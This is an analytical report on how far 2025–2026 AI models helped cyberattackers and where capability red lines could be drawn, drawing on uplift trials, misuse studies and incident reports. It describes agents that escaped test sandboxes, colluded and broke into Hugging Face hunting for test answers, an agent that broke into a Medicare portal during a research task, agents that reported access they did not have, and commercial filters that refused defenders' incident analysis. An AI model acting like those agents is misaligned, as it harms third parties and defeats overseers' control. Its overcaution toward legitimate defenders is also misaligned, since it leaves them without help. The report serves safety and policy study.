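RAND ran the first trial for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. It studied 157 people less skilled than expert attackers, because researchers knew little about how AI affects that group. A randomly chosen half could use leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other half worked without AI. RAND set three attack chains, which involved working through networks, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws. Participants had eight hours.

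On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants, some of whom had a background in security. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the differences in completion were not statistically significant, so they could plausibly be due to chance alone.

That doesn't show that AI made no difference. Suppose 48% of 40 novices with AI finished, compared with 30% of 40 novices without it. The gap would be 18 points, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fits the data reasonably well, would run from about −3 to 39 points. The result would be consistent both with AI being no help and with AI more than doubling the success rate.

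The harder chains are even less informative about small effects. If AI had raised a participant's chance of finishing from 0.1% to 1%, there would still have been a 46% chance that none of the roughly 78 people with AI finished, so RAND could have missed a tenfold improvement. But RAND would have noticed a very large effect. If AI had enabled a third of them to finish, about 26 people would have finished. The trial is therefore good evidence that the chatbots of 2025 did not turn ordinary people into capable attackers within a working day.

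AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift, because the models seemed to give people basic skills and the motivation to continue. This is component uplift on the easy steps rather than at the bottleneck, so it might matter mainly by encouraging more people to try.

Among only those participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though neither difference was statistically significant. If AI enabled some weaker participants to finish slowly rather than fail, the comparison would understate how much time it saved the others.

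Safeguards also affected the results. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at least once, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. The trial measured how much models helped people with safeguards on, whereas AISI usually tests what models can do with safeguards off. People using a model without safeguards might have gained more.

### The same challenges with newer agents

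These results were out of date by the time RAND published them in May 2026. Its researchers had already given the same challenges to the coding agent Claude Code, using Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In June, RAND reported that the agent had solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

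RAND concluded that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do what novices and technical users could not do in 2025. The inference is reasonable, but it is based on researchers operating the agent, not on a second trial with novices. One model also built on progress an earlier model had left on a target, which saved time and money.

RAND changed both the models and the way people used them. Participants in the trial consulted chatbots and did the work themselves, while Claude Code did the work directly. Some of the difficulty in 2025 may therefore have come from the chat format rather than the models' lack of ability. Real attackers were not limited to chat, since the spies whose campaign Anthropic disrupted in September 2025 used an agent.

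The second set of results partly supports both sides of the dispute over autonomy. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, never completed AISI's simulated company network, so a red line set there would not have covered it. Yet it could carry out attacks that almost everyone in RAND's trial had failed to complete. But the big change for beginners came when the model could do nearly all of the work, as supporters of an autonomy line would expect. A line at automated attacks on weak targets, like the one Google dropped in 2025, might have covered this ability, but OpenAI's Critical level would not have.

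### Security testers with and without an agent

The second trial provides the best experimental evidence that a model can make people much more dangerous without being able to complete the attack itself. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied penetration testing, where organisations authorise people to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. They matched 40 participants in pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly gave one person in each pair Claude Code running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They chose this model partly because it rarely refused requests during authorised testing.

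Participants had eight hours to attack identical copies of a network. The network had an outer zone that they could reach directly and internal networks behind it. They chose their own routes and reported what they found. Two experts graded each distinct finding from 1 point, for information with no demonstrated harm, to 8, for complete control of a system. The researchers also ran the agent once without a human operator.

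| Result | People with AI | People without AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 | – |
| Best score | 135 | 158 | – |
| Mean number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Produced findings inside the internal networks | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Tested systems they had no permission to test | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, which would very rarely happen by chance. The success rate for reaching the internal networks was 50 percentage points higher with AI. With so few people, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 24 to 76 points, but even the low end is a large effect.

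The agent working alone scored higher than the average person with AI, but all its findings were in the outer zone. It kept working on one system that led nowhere. A participant whose agent was stuck on the same system told it to try another, and from there it got into the internal networks. A second participant's agent reported that it had run out of options, but it found a way in after the participant told it to keep looking. A third participant accepted a similar report and stopped.

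In these cases, the human supplied the step that was blocking the attack, while the model did most of the technical work. This is the reverse of Model B, which builds an exploit for a team that does everything else. But both arrangements raise the same problem for a red line at full autonomy. A test of this agent alone would have shown that it couldn't get into the internal networks, although it helped most of its users get in.

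However, one run is weak evidence of what the agent can do alone. Seven of the 20 people with AI also failed to reach the internal networks, and a single failure would be unsurprising even if the agent had a 50% chance of getting in by itself. The trial is strong evidence that people with the agent did better than people without it, but only weak evidence that they did better than the agent alone.

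The participants also intervened often. Yu and colleagues counted 1,131 human interventions, or about one per person every eight and a half minutes. In nearly half of them, participants told the agent what to do next, and in about a fifth they restricted or stopped what it was doing. Some of the restrictions kept the agent within the authorised systems, which a criminal might not care about. But the participants were much more involved than an attacker who steps in twice per operation, so we can't tell from this trial how well the agent would do with that little supervision.

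### Why the two trials differ

The trials differed in too many ways to attribute the gap between their results to one cause. Yu and colleagues used a newer model that seldom refused, and they ran it as an agent instead of a chatbot. Their participants were also better prepared, since all 40 broke into at least one system in the outer zone.

They also gave points to participants who got halfway into the network, whereas RAND's main measure was whether people completed a chain. A graded score can show a gain even when few people finish, so it is better for measuring component uplift. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who work on such trials and describe standard sets of tasks as one emerging solution to the trials' problems. If trials used the same tasks, researchers could at least tell whether a change in the results came from the people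 or the AI.

The results of both trials can be generalised only to a limited extent. Yu and colleagues tested one network and one AI set-up. The median participant without AI reported only two findings in eight hours, so many of them were probably not elite attackers. A participant without AI got the highest score, and the group without AI made 16 distinct findings that the AI group missed. Two people without AI entered the internal networks by a route that no AI user successfully used, while 12 of the 13 AI users who got in did so through the same system. AI may therefore lead attackers towards the same routes and away from less obvious ones.

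### What experts gain

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) reports the one experiment designed to compare experts with novices, and the experts gained almost nothing from AI. The experiment studied reverse engineering, which means figuring out how a program operates without its original source code. Attackers need this skill to find flaws in commercial software, and defenders need it to study malicious programs.

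The experiment involved 24 novices and 24 experts. Each participant worked on two programs and had AI features for one, chosen at random. AI raised the novices' rate of understanding by about 98%, to the experts' level. The experts' performance barely changed, and the AI's false claims sometimes harmed it, especially when the experts were looking for vulnerabilities.

These results suggest that help with a hard step doesn't always benefit experts most. But the researchers recruited participants in 2024 and 2025, when models were much weaker, and didn't let them run the programs they were studying. Participants also didn't have to build an exploit. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how much AI helps an expert in 2026 who can ask a model for an exploit and test whether it works.

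AI may increase experts' speed more than the range of tasks they can do. In the same study, AI made participants up to 2.4 times faster at assessing parts of a program that used well-known algorithms.

### Legal hacking contests

Contests involve more skilled people but provide weaker comparisons. In a contest run by Hack The Box, a company that provides hacking exercises and training, 120 teams used AI and 958 did not, SecurityBrief UK reported. The AI teams' advantage was largest on medium-difficulty tasks, where Hack The Box puts it at 3.89 times. Among the top 5% of teams, AI users solved tasks at 1.69 times the rate of the others. The elite AI teams, which kept people involved, also finished challenges three to four times faster.

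The best team without AI nevertheless solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32. If this pattern holds for real attacks, AI helps the best attackers more by increasing how much they can do than by giving them new abilities. But the teams chose whether to use AI, so those that did may have differed from the others in skill, preparation or motivation. Hack The Box also sells training, so it stands to benefit from the conclusion that companies need people who can direct AI.

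Skill at using AI may matter as much as skill at hacking. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) analysed 2,299 messages that students and other competitors sent to an AI assistant during a live contest. People who knew little about such contests but a lot about AI achieved competitive scores, while those with moderate contest experience who were new to AI solved few challenges. Less skilled users often just repeated a request in the hope of a better answer.

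A trial that divides people only by their security skills could therefore miss the novices who gain most. Criminals who use AI may have spent months practising with it, unlike someone who joins a trial for a day. The average gain among volunteers would then underestimate the gain for the people a threshold is meant to address.

### Professional use and help for defenders

Surveys suggest that professional testers now normally use AI but don't normally let it work unsupervised. Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with experience of penetration testing, almost all apparently in mainland China. Of the 159 who used AI, 87% said it still needed some human intervention, usually at important decisions. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports research by the industry body CREST, which found that 81% of companies offering tests modelled on real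 threats used AI beyond experiments, though with limited autonomy.

People may limit an AI's autonomy even when it is capable of more. In the survey by Yu and colleagues, 85% of respondents would keep people involved even if AI could do all the technical work, most commonly to control risk and keep the AI within agreed limits. Attackers have less reason to worry about damaging their targets, so they might hand over more of the work than legitimate testers do, but they would still have to worry about an agent exposing them by acting too conspicuously.

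AI also helps defenders, which trials of attackers don't measure. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), people with little experience of network data became significantly better at detecting intrusions when they worked with a language model. AISI's staff used models to look for faulty settings in the institute's own cloud systems, and got clearer results from methods that involved more human effort. The exercise had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the models added.

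It is also harder to tell whether AI has helped a defender. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes an experiment on repairing flaws in which a patch counts as secure only if it passes hidden security tests as well as visible ones. If researchers measured only speed, they might count a quick but useless repair as a benefit.

### Using autonomy tests in place of trials

A model that completes an attack alone can probably help a beginner complete it, provided that the beginner can operate the model and its safeguards don't interfere. RAND's second set of tests relies on this reasoning. But the agent in the trial by Yu and colleagues failed alone and still greatly helped the people who used it. Success in an autonomy test is therefore a sign of uplift, but failure doesn't prove that a model is safe to give to attackers.

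Trials with people can fill that gap, but they are slow. RAND published its first trial at least eight months after starting it, longer than the seven months between OpenAI's first High model and its first Critical one. A company that waited for such a trial before adding safeguards would be relying on evidence about models it had already replaced. Smaller trials of single steps would be faster. RAND also recommends that governments require developers to report the uplift their models provide.

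Critics of an autonomy line can't yet cite the 2025 chatbots as a proven source of large uplift for novices. They have much better evidence that a 2026 agent helps people with some skill, at least in one undefended test network. Their claim about elite attackers is still untested. Testing it would require comparing how long experienced exploit developers take to break well-defended software with and without AI. Ablon and Bogart found a median of 22 days per exploit in 2017, so a trial in which 40 experts each built one exploit could take up to 880 days of combined work.

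## Misuse and accidents: how much human direction was there

The attackers Anthropic caught misusing its models between March 2025 and March 2026 mostly wanted help preparing attacks that they then ran themselves. One group of spies gave an AI agent most of the work but made the main decisions themselves. The best-documented break-ins that nobody ordered were accidents at OpenAI in mid-2026. A red line at full autonomy would have missed most of the deliberate misuse, and the accidents would not have shown up in a measure of uplift, meaning how much a model helps human attackers.

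| Case | Who was affected | What the AI did | What people decided | Known harm | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 832 banned accounts, 2025–26 | Not disclosed | Mostly helped to write malware and hide it | Most of the rest | Not disclosed | Anthropic |
| Spying campaign, 2025 | About 30 organisations | Most of the break-in work | Targets, checks on findings, the final theft | Theft of internal records | Anthropic |
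| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face, OpenAI, a few account holders | Chose the victim and ran the break-in | To run a hacking test with reduced safeguards | Access to private data and credentials, and a large clean-up | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | An Australian government agency | Broke in during a research task | To assign the research | Access to non-public files | OpenAI and the Australian government |

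### Attackers who used AI for part of the work

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. It matched 13,873 observed actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods. The catalogue sorts methods into 14 groups, from studying a target to causing the final damage, and attackers had used Claude for at least one method in every group.

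The accounts used Claude mainly to prepare for attacks. Two thirds sought help writing malware, and 65% wanted to make malicious files harder to detect. More than half wanted help collecting data from compromised computers, and a similar share wanted help getting past security software. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used Claude to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Less than 9% of the recorded actions involved gaining higher privileges, moving through the network, removing data or causing damage.

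These attackers asked for help with individual parts of an attack. Their requests fit the cost survey by Rodriguez and colleagues, in which preparing the tools was the most expensive stage of an attack. A threshold at end-to-end autonomy would not restrict a model for giving this kind of help.

The study can't show how much Claude's help mattered, though, because Guru and colleagues don't report how many of the attacks succeeded or how the attackers would have done without it. They also don't say whether anyone used Claude to find a zero-day, so the study is little use for judging an exploit builder like Model B.

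### What marked out the most dangerous accounts

Anthropic gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the attacker's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model could contribute, and up to 30 for the actual or possible consequences. Using Claude to move through a victim's network was the strongest marker of a high score. Accounts that did so averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

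Guru and colleagues found that attackers' technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with their score once skill was removed from it. The number of techniques an attacker used correlated with the score at 0.27, so each measure explains less than a tenth of the variation. Whether people used Claude through a chat window or as an agent also made little difference. The highest-scoring attackers stood out because they used the model for live work inside a network, whereas most of the others used it to build things beforehand.

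That finding is partly a product of the scoring. Someone already inside a victim's network can do more damage than someone still writing malware, so a score that counts possible consequences tends to rank the first person higher. Claude itself also graded the attackers' skill. The pattern is plausible, but it would be more convincing if Anthropic had compared the scores with victims' losses.

The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Requests for help shifted from writing tools and phishing toward finding accounts and extracting data. Anthropic acknowledges that better detection may explain part of the rise in scores. Better models could also have raised scores without any change in attackers' behavior, because the score includes what the model could contribute.

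### The spying campaign of 2025

The attacker that scored the maximum of 100 was GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies, according to Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*. Anthropic disclosed the campaign in November 2025. It confirmed only a handful of break-ins, but the victims included government and critical infrastructure organisations in more than one country.

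The group ran the coding agent Claude Code with ordinary, publicly available security-testing tools. The agent surveyed targets, exploited weaknesses, collected credentials and moved through victims' networks, often deciding for itself what to try next. It gathered tens of thousands of internal records and prepared them for download. People chose the targets and set the objectives, and a person directed the final download.

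Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80–90% of the work is a poor measure of who controlled the operation, because people made the most consequential decisions. The estimate may also leave out work people did in advance. Irregular says the attackers put their effort into the software that connected Claude to the other tools, and a skilled team could have spent weeks on that before the first break-in.

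The agent also reported access it didn't have and presented public information as an important discovery. People had to check whether stolen credentials worked and which findings were worth pursuing, and this slowed the campaign. Supporters of a red line at full autonomy can cite this as a real example of human working time limiting an attack.

### Whether an autonomy line would have covered the campaign

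A capability threshold applies to a model rather than an attack, so whether Claude had crossed a red line at end-to-end attacks depends on what tests would have shown in autumn 2025. Irregular found that the public models of the time still needed people's help to carry out a whole intrusion. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released about three months after it disclosed the campaign, still failed every attempt to take over AISI's simulated company network. A developer with this red line could therefore have correctly said that its model was below it, even while spies were using the model to break into government systems.

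A line at autonomous exploitation would probably not have helped either. The group relied on familiar tools and known techniques, not on a rare exploit. The California and New York laws would probably not have counted the campaign as autonomous, even if it had caused enough damage, because people picked the victims, checked the results and directed the theft.

Supporters of the line can still reasonably reply that automation is the ability to watch. Several low-risk accounts in Anthropic's study used more techniques than the spies did. The spies differed in having one agent carry out many stages in a row, which supports this view. But they gained this advantage well before the automation was complete, so the campaign is evidence against waiting until humans make no decisions at all.

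The operation's degree of autonomy is open to dispute. Irregular wrote in one article that the model "quietly runs most of the intrusion end to end". In another, it described the same campaign as a skilled team getting "tactically useful assistance" from a model whose output the team routinely checked. Both descriptions are based on Anthropic's account. Anthropic could see what the group asked of Claude but saw much less of what the operators did elsewhere. Outsiders cannot recalculate the 80–90% figure.

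### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test how well several of its models could build exploits. The models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products and ran in environments that were supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got out of these environments, worked together and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

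People decided to run the test, ask for exploits and reduce the safeguards, but nobody chose Hugging Face as a target or approved an attack on it. The agents found and used zero-days, divided the work among themselves and left messages for one another. Some recognised that they were acting outside their task, and a few refused to take part. One agent hesitated over an unauthorised action but went ahead after another agent gave it permission.

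The break-in didn't improve the agents' scores. OpenAI says most of them already had the answers they needed, but wrongly believed that the test would also check how they had got them. The agents discussed tasks with one another, and 93% of those tasks came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI concluded that the agents needed a safe way to give up and has begun rewarding models for recognising an impossible task and stopping.

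Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets. It rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, hired forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It also advised users to replace their access tokens.

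The agents also accessed four accounts on four other services during the incident, according to OpenAI (2026). A customer of the cloud company Modal was affected too, though Modal told Axios that its own platform was not compromised (*Second OpenAI agent incident tied to cybersecurity testing benchmark*, 2026). Inside OpenAI, agents caused an outage and later gained administrator control of a group of research machines. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

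### How the two companies noticed

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the connection only when it contacted Hugging Face about credentials found in OpenAI's own investigation. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen an agent communicating and using the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with the outage in early July did not understand how significant this was, and the company restarted the tests after repairing the affected system.

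Hugging Face, the victim, then tried to use other companies' commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models blocked the requests because their filters could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. It switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. Any threshold that triggers strict filters creates this kind of problem for defenders, and the problem is worse if the threshold is low enough to cover models they use every day.

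OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and said it involved state-of-the-art abilities. A later review by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, drew on nearly 700 security chiefs and was more measured. iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise* portrays the agents as highly skilled in places and confused in others. They still broke into a real company. Because many agents worked at once, one could fail repeatedly without stopping the others.

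In response, OpenAI locked away the research model and extended its monitoring of agents' written reasoning to tests like this one. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also had two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, independently investigate the agents' behaviour.

### A research task that led to a Medicare portal

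The Australian case began in June 2026, when OpenAI gave an internal agent the ordinary task of researching medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. It then broke into a portal for statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

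Acting Prime Minister Richard Marles described the impact as "relatively minor" in Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). He said that the data was aggregated statistics, that the agent had seen no individual's medical records, and that the system had not been compromised in any way. The last claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's notice, which Information Age quotes. According to the notice, the agent had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had deleted anything or kept its access.

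Nobody at OpenAI noticed the break-in for weeks. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. The company did not tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for public tip-offs. Staff found the message the next day. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email was sent and 92 days after the break-in.

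White calls the Australian Medicare portal breach the first publicly disclosed case of an AI agent accessing a government website without human instruction (*Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach*). A person had given the agent its research task but had not told it to break in anywhere. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later apologised to Australian parliamentarians (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

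The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), judged the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It concluded that the incident mattered less for its immediate effects than for what it revealed about Australia's preparedness, and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. The government accepted all 18 recommendations in November, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), but this did not create a duty to report.

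Other developers' models have also acted outside their instructions. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had accessed the systems of three outside organisations during tests, Sibenco reports. AAP reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 unsanctioned actions in tests at AISI.

### Why uplift would not have warned of the accidents

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps attackers, so it doesn't cover the accidents, which had no attacker. A company could show that its model barely helped criminals, perhaps because it refused their requests, and its agent could still break into a hospital's network while looking for data. This is the best argument for keeping autonomy among the abilities that thresholds cover.

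But OpenAI's autonomy threshold didn't provide a warning either. Models that OpenAI had not rated Critical found zero-days and broke into Hugging Face's live systems without instructions to do so. They may not have met the formal conditions for that rating. Astra, the first model to receive it, was not involved. The agents also pooled their discoveries, and OpenAI thinks this took them well beyond what any one of them could have done alone. A test that runs each agent separately would not measure the effect of this sharing.

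The risk of an accident also depends on what a model is inclined to do. After the incident, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems to see whether the models would attack those targets instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests. Astra never tried, although it was much better at hacking. If that result holds outside the tests, Astra, which was above the threshold, was less likely to cause this kind of accident than Sol, which was below it.

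Containment was the other missing protection. In later tests with ExploitGym, OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold in the ordinary ChatGPT set-up. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors.

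Both accidents happened inside OpenAI, during testing or other internal work. Safeguards that start when a model goes on sale would have come too late, whatever ability triggered them. Those safeguards would start in time for much deliberate misuse, since most criminals can't use a model until a company releases it or someone steals it.

Both accidents did little harm compared with ordinary crime, and far less than the $1 billion or 50 casualties specified in the Californian and New York laws. The accidents show that AI agents can choose and attack a victim unprompted, but not that such attacks have yet done more damage than people using AI as a tool.

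### What companies can see and choose to report

Most of the record of misuse comes from the companies whose models attackers used. Anthropic can study Claude accounts but not what the same people do with a rival's model, and no company can monitor a model that someone has downloaded. Irregular points out that a group could divide a campaign among several providers, so that each sees only a fragment. To each provider, AI might then appear to have given only partial help, even if it had done nearly all the work.

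Anthropic's study also included only the 832 banned accounts whose activity it could describe in enough detail. Accounts that used Claude for long, complicated operations probably left more detail than accounts that asked for one piece of code, so the study may overstate how much of an attack a typical criminal delegates to AI. However, the most careful attackers may have avoided a ban.

Companies also decide which accidents the public hears about. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a wiki site and used it to exchange tips on cheating in tests. OpenAI regarded this as similar to incidents it had already disclosed, and argued that the industry had no standard for reporting unintended behaviour. Without a standard, the public cannot tell whether a company with few published accidents has safer models or is more secretive. A simple count of published accidents would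 penalise OpenAI for disclosing more than most companies.

There is no common measure of autonomy either. Anthropic estimated AI's share of the work in the spying campaign, while Hugging Face described its intrusion as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system" before it knew who had started the agents or why. The MITRE catalogue has no entry for an agent that links the stages of an attack or changes its plan without a person. So although Guru and colleagues could fit all 13,873 of their observations into the catalogue, they had no standard way to record what made GTG-1002 unusual. Anthropic is discussing new categories with MITRE.

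## Other places to draw the line, tried on the same events

A red line at full autonomy would have taken effect too late for the 2025 spying campaign, whereas a line at the point where models help skilled teams might have taken effect in time. But earlier lines also cover work that protects people, and there is no agreed way to measure the help they are meant to limit. The proposals fall into seven kinds, and five events from 2025 and 2026 show how differently they would have worked.

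### The seven candidates

Supporters of an autonomy line disagree about how high to set it. Researchers from IAPS describe "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents" in Just Security, meaning agents that could run whole campaigns without human help and match the best criminal groups and state hackers. A line there would be higher than OpenAI's Critical level, which a model can reach just by building exploits without human help. The IDAIS statement sets a lower line, ruling out any autonomous attack that causes serious losses. The Emirati company G42 includes automated attacks on unsecured targets in its threshold if they could cause critical damage, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*.

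Lines based on cost or time quantify how much a model helps an attacker. The same paper gives several examples. Magic, an AI company, sets its threshold at a model that makes finding zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker. OpenAI's 2023 draft suggested a doubling of operators' productivity. Meta's example is a model that can find and exploit a flaw for much less than the black market price, when human experts would need a month or more to find it.

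CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* proposes measuring how close a model brings a particular attacker to a particular harm. The attacker's own money, skill and access provide part of what the harm requires, and the model supplies some of the rest. The same model may give an expert team everything it still lacks but leave a novice far short. The article therefore recommends separate tests with novices, experts, organisations and states, and a developer could set a separate line for each.

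The Frontier Model Forum suggests testing models on five bottlenecks:

- planning an attack
- discovering a zero-day exploit
- developing complex malware
- gaining higher privileges, for example by moving through a system
- attacking a hardened target autonomously

For each task, the developer asks whether the model does significantly better than other available resources. The attack on a hardened target has to be autonomous, but for the other four tasks, helping a person also counts. The Forum wants developers to weigh the results together but doesn't say how many of the tasks a model must pass.

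Anterola and colleagues propose several tiers. A model reaches the lowest by taking over AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, within 100 million tokens. Higher tiers cover the autonomous discovery of flaws and complete intrusions into hardened targets. To stop one lucky run from deciding the result, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the statistical method they chose, a single success always puts the lower end above zero (at about 0.25% for one success in ten runs).

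The rule therefore amounts to "at least one success", and the number of attempts determines how strict it is. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would have a 40% chance of reaching the tier in 10 attempts and 92% in 50.

The table gives one version of each line, for use in the comparison below. Italics mark judgements in both tables.

| Line | Supporters | Version used here | What crossing it requires |
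|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | IDAIS, Meta | Completes a whole attack on any target, given only a goal | IDAIS would allow no such system |
| Zero-day exploits | OpenAI, Meta | Finds and exploits flaws in hardened software, unaided | OpenAI requires safeguards during development, and a halt until it has specified them |
| Help for novices | Microsoft | Lets beginners complete serious attacks | *Refusals and monitoring before release* |
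| Help for skilled teams | CSIS, partly Microsoft | Lets experts complete attacks they otherwise couldn't, or many more of them | *Vetting of users who want the strongest hacking abilities* |
| Lower cost | Magic | Makes a hard step ten times cheaper or faster for an expert | *Vetting, as for skilled teams* |
| Bottleneck tests | Frontier Model Forum, Irregular, RAND | Helps significantly with at least one of the Forum's five tasks | *Limits on help with that task* |
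| Tiers | Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI | Reaches any of Anterola and colleagues' tiers | Stronger safeguards at higher tiers |

### What each line would have covered

The next table shows whether the AI involved in each event had crossed each line, based on evidence that is now public. Developers had less evidence at the time.

| Line | DARPA final, August 2025 | Spying campaign, September 2025 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Hugging Face, July 2026 | Astra, September 2026 |
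|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | No, systems only had to cause crashes | No, people chose targets and directed the theft | *Partly*, took over a weak network once given access | Yes, agents chose and breached a victim | *Yes*, for weak targets |
| Zero-day exploits | No, the contest required none | No, attackers used familiar tools | *Probably*, Anthropic reported them for major browsers and operating systems | *Unclear*, agents used zero-days, but the strength of the defences is uncertain | *Yes*, for one browser and one operating system |
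| Help for novices | *No*, the systems were too hard to run | *Unclear*, the evidence conflicts | *Probably*, engineers without security training got exploits | Not measured | *Probably*, without safeguards |
| Help for skilled teams | *Probably*, for finding flaws | *Probably*, AI did most of the work | *Probably*, one company found many more flaws with new models | Not measured | *Probably*, without safeguards |
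| Lower cost | *Unclear*, no comparison with people | *Unclear*, nobody measured the savings | *Probably*, built exploits in hours | Not measured | *Probably*, built a browser chain in 41 hours |
| Bottleneck tests | *Yes*, finding flaws | *Yes*, moving through networks | *Yes*, building exploits | *Yes*, several tasks | *Yes*, several tasks |
| Tiers | *Discovery tier only* | No, no model of the time completed the range | Lowest tier, *probably discovery too* | Lowest tier | *Discovery tier*, with the top tier unclear until December |

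Only the lines at skilled teams and bottlenecks would probably have covered Claude before the spying campaign, and even that is uncertain because nobody compared the spies' results with what they could have done without AI. Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80–90% of the work doesn't show how much cheaper the campaign became. If that work would also have made up 80–90% of the cost, and the AI were free, the campaign would have become five to ten times cheaper, and only the top of that range would reach Magic's line.

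The evidence on novices conflicts. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* reports that in early 2025 a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month, demanding up to $500,000. RAND's trial, which began that September, found no clear improvement in people's ability to complete whole attacks. One explanation is that the criminal had an agent and RAND's participants had chatbots. Another is that many similar criminals failed and nobody heard about them.

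The tiers would have missed the spying campaign because no model had yet completed The Last Ones. But DARPA's contest systems had arguably reached the higher discovery tier a month earlier. Anterola and colleagues give another example, AI agents that found 203 confirmed zero-days in open-source software. Models don't have to gain abilities in the order of the tiers, so a developer can't skip the test for a higher tier just because its model failed the lowest one. The proposal partly allows for this by tracking whole attacks separately from finding and exploiting flaws.

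The comparison favours lines that are easy to cross. The bottleneck tests do best in the table, but a line that every model crossed would do equally well. A fairer comparison would include many ordinary models that caused no harm, to show how often each line gives a false alarm. A bottleneck line would arguably have given a false alarm at the DARPA final, because it would have restricted systems built to repair software.

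### Defenders need the same abilities

Attackers and defenders look for the same flaws, so a limit on finding or exploiting them affects both. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its restrictions on Astra would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses. OpenAI also warned that its monitors might stop long tasks that didn't appear to involve security. In July, commercial models had refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack on its systems. Willison (2026) called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure.

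This is a good reason not to ban models that cross a low line, but crossing one can trigger milder restrictions. A developer could let everyone use a model to find flaws and prove they exist, and vet only users who want working exploits against hardened software. Defenders can often fix a flaw without an exploit, so many would lose little. Those who need exploits, such as professional security testers, could apply for access.

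Vetting also has drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum points out that people can fake credentials and that small organisations may lack the staff to meet strict requirements. Vetting may also have to be extremely effective. Anterola and colleagues estimate that, for a model like Mythos Preview, access controls would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. That implies public access would add roughly $67 billion a year in harm.

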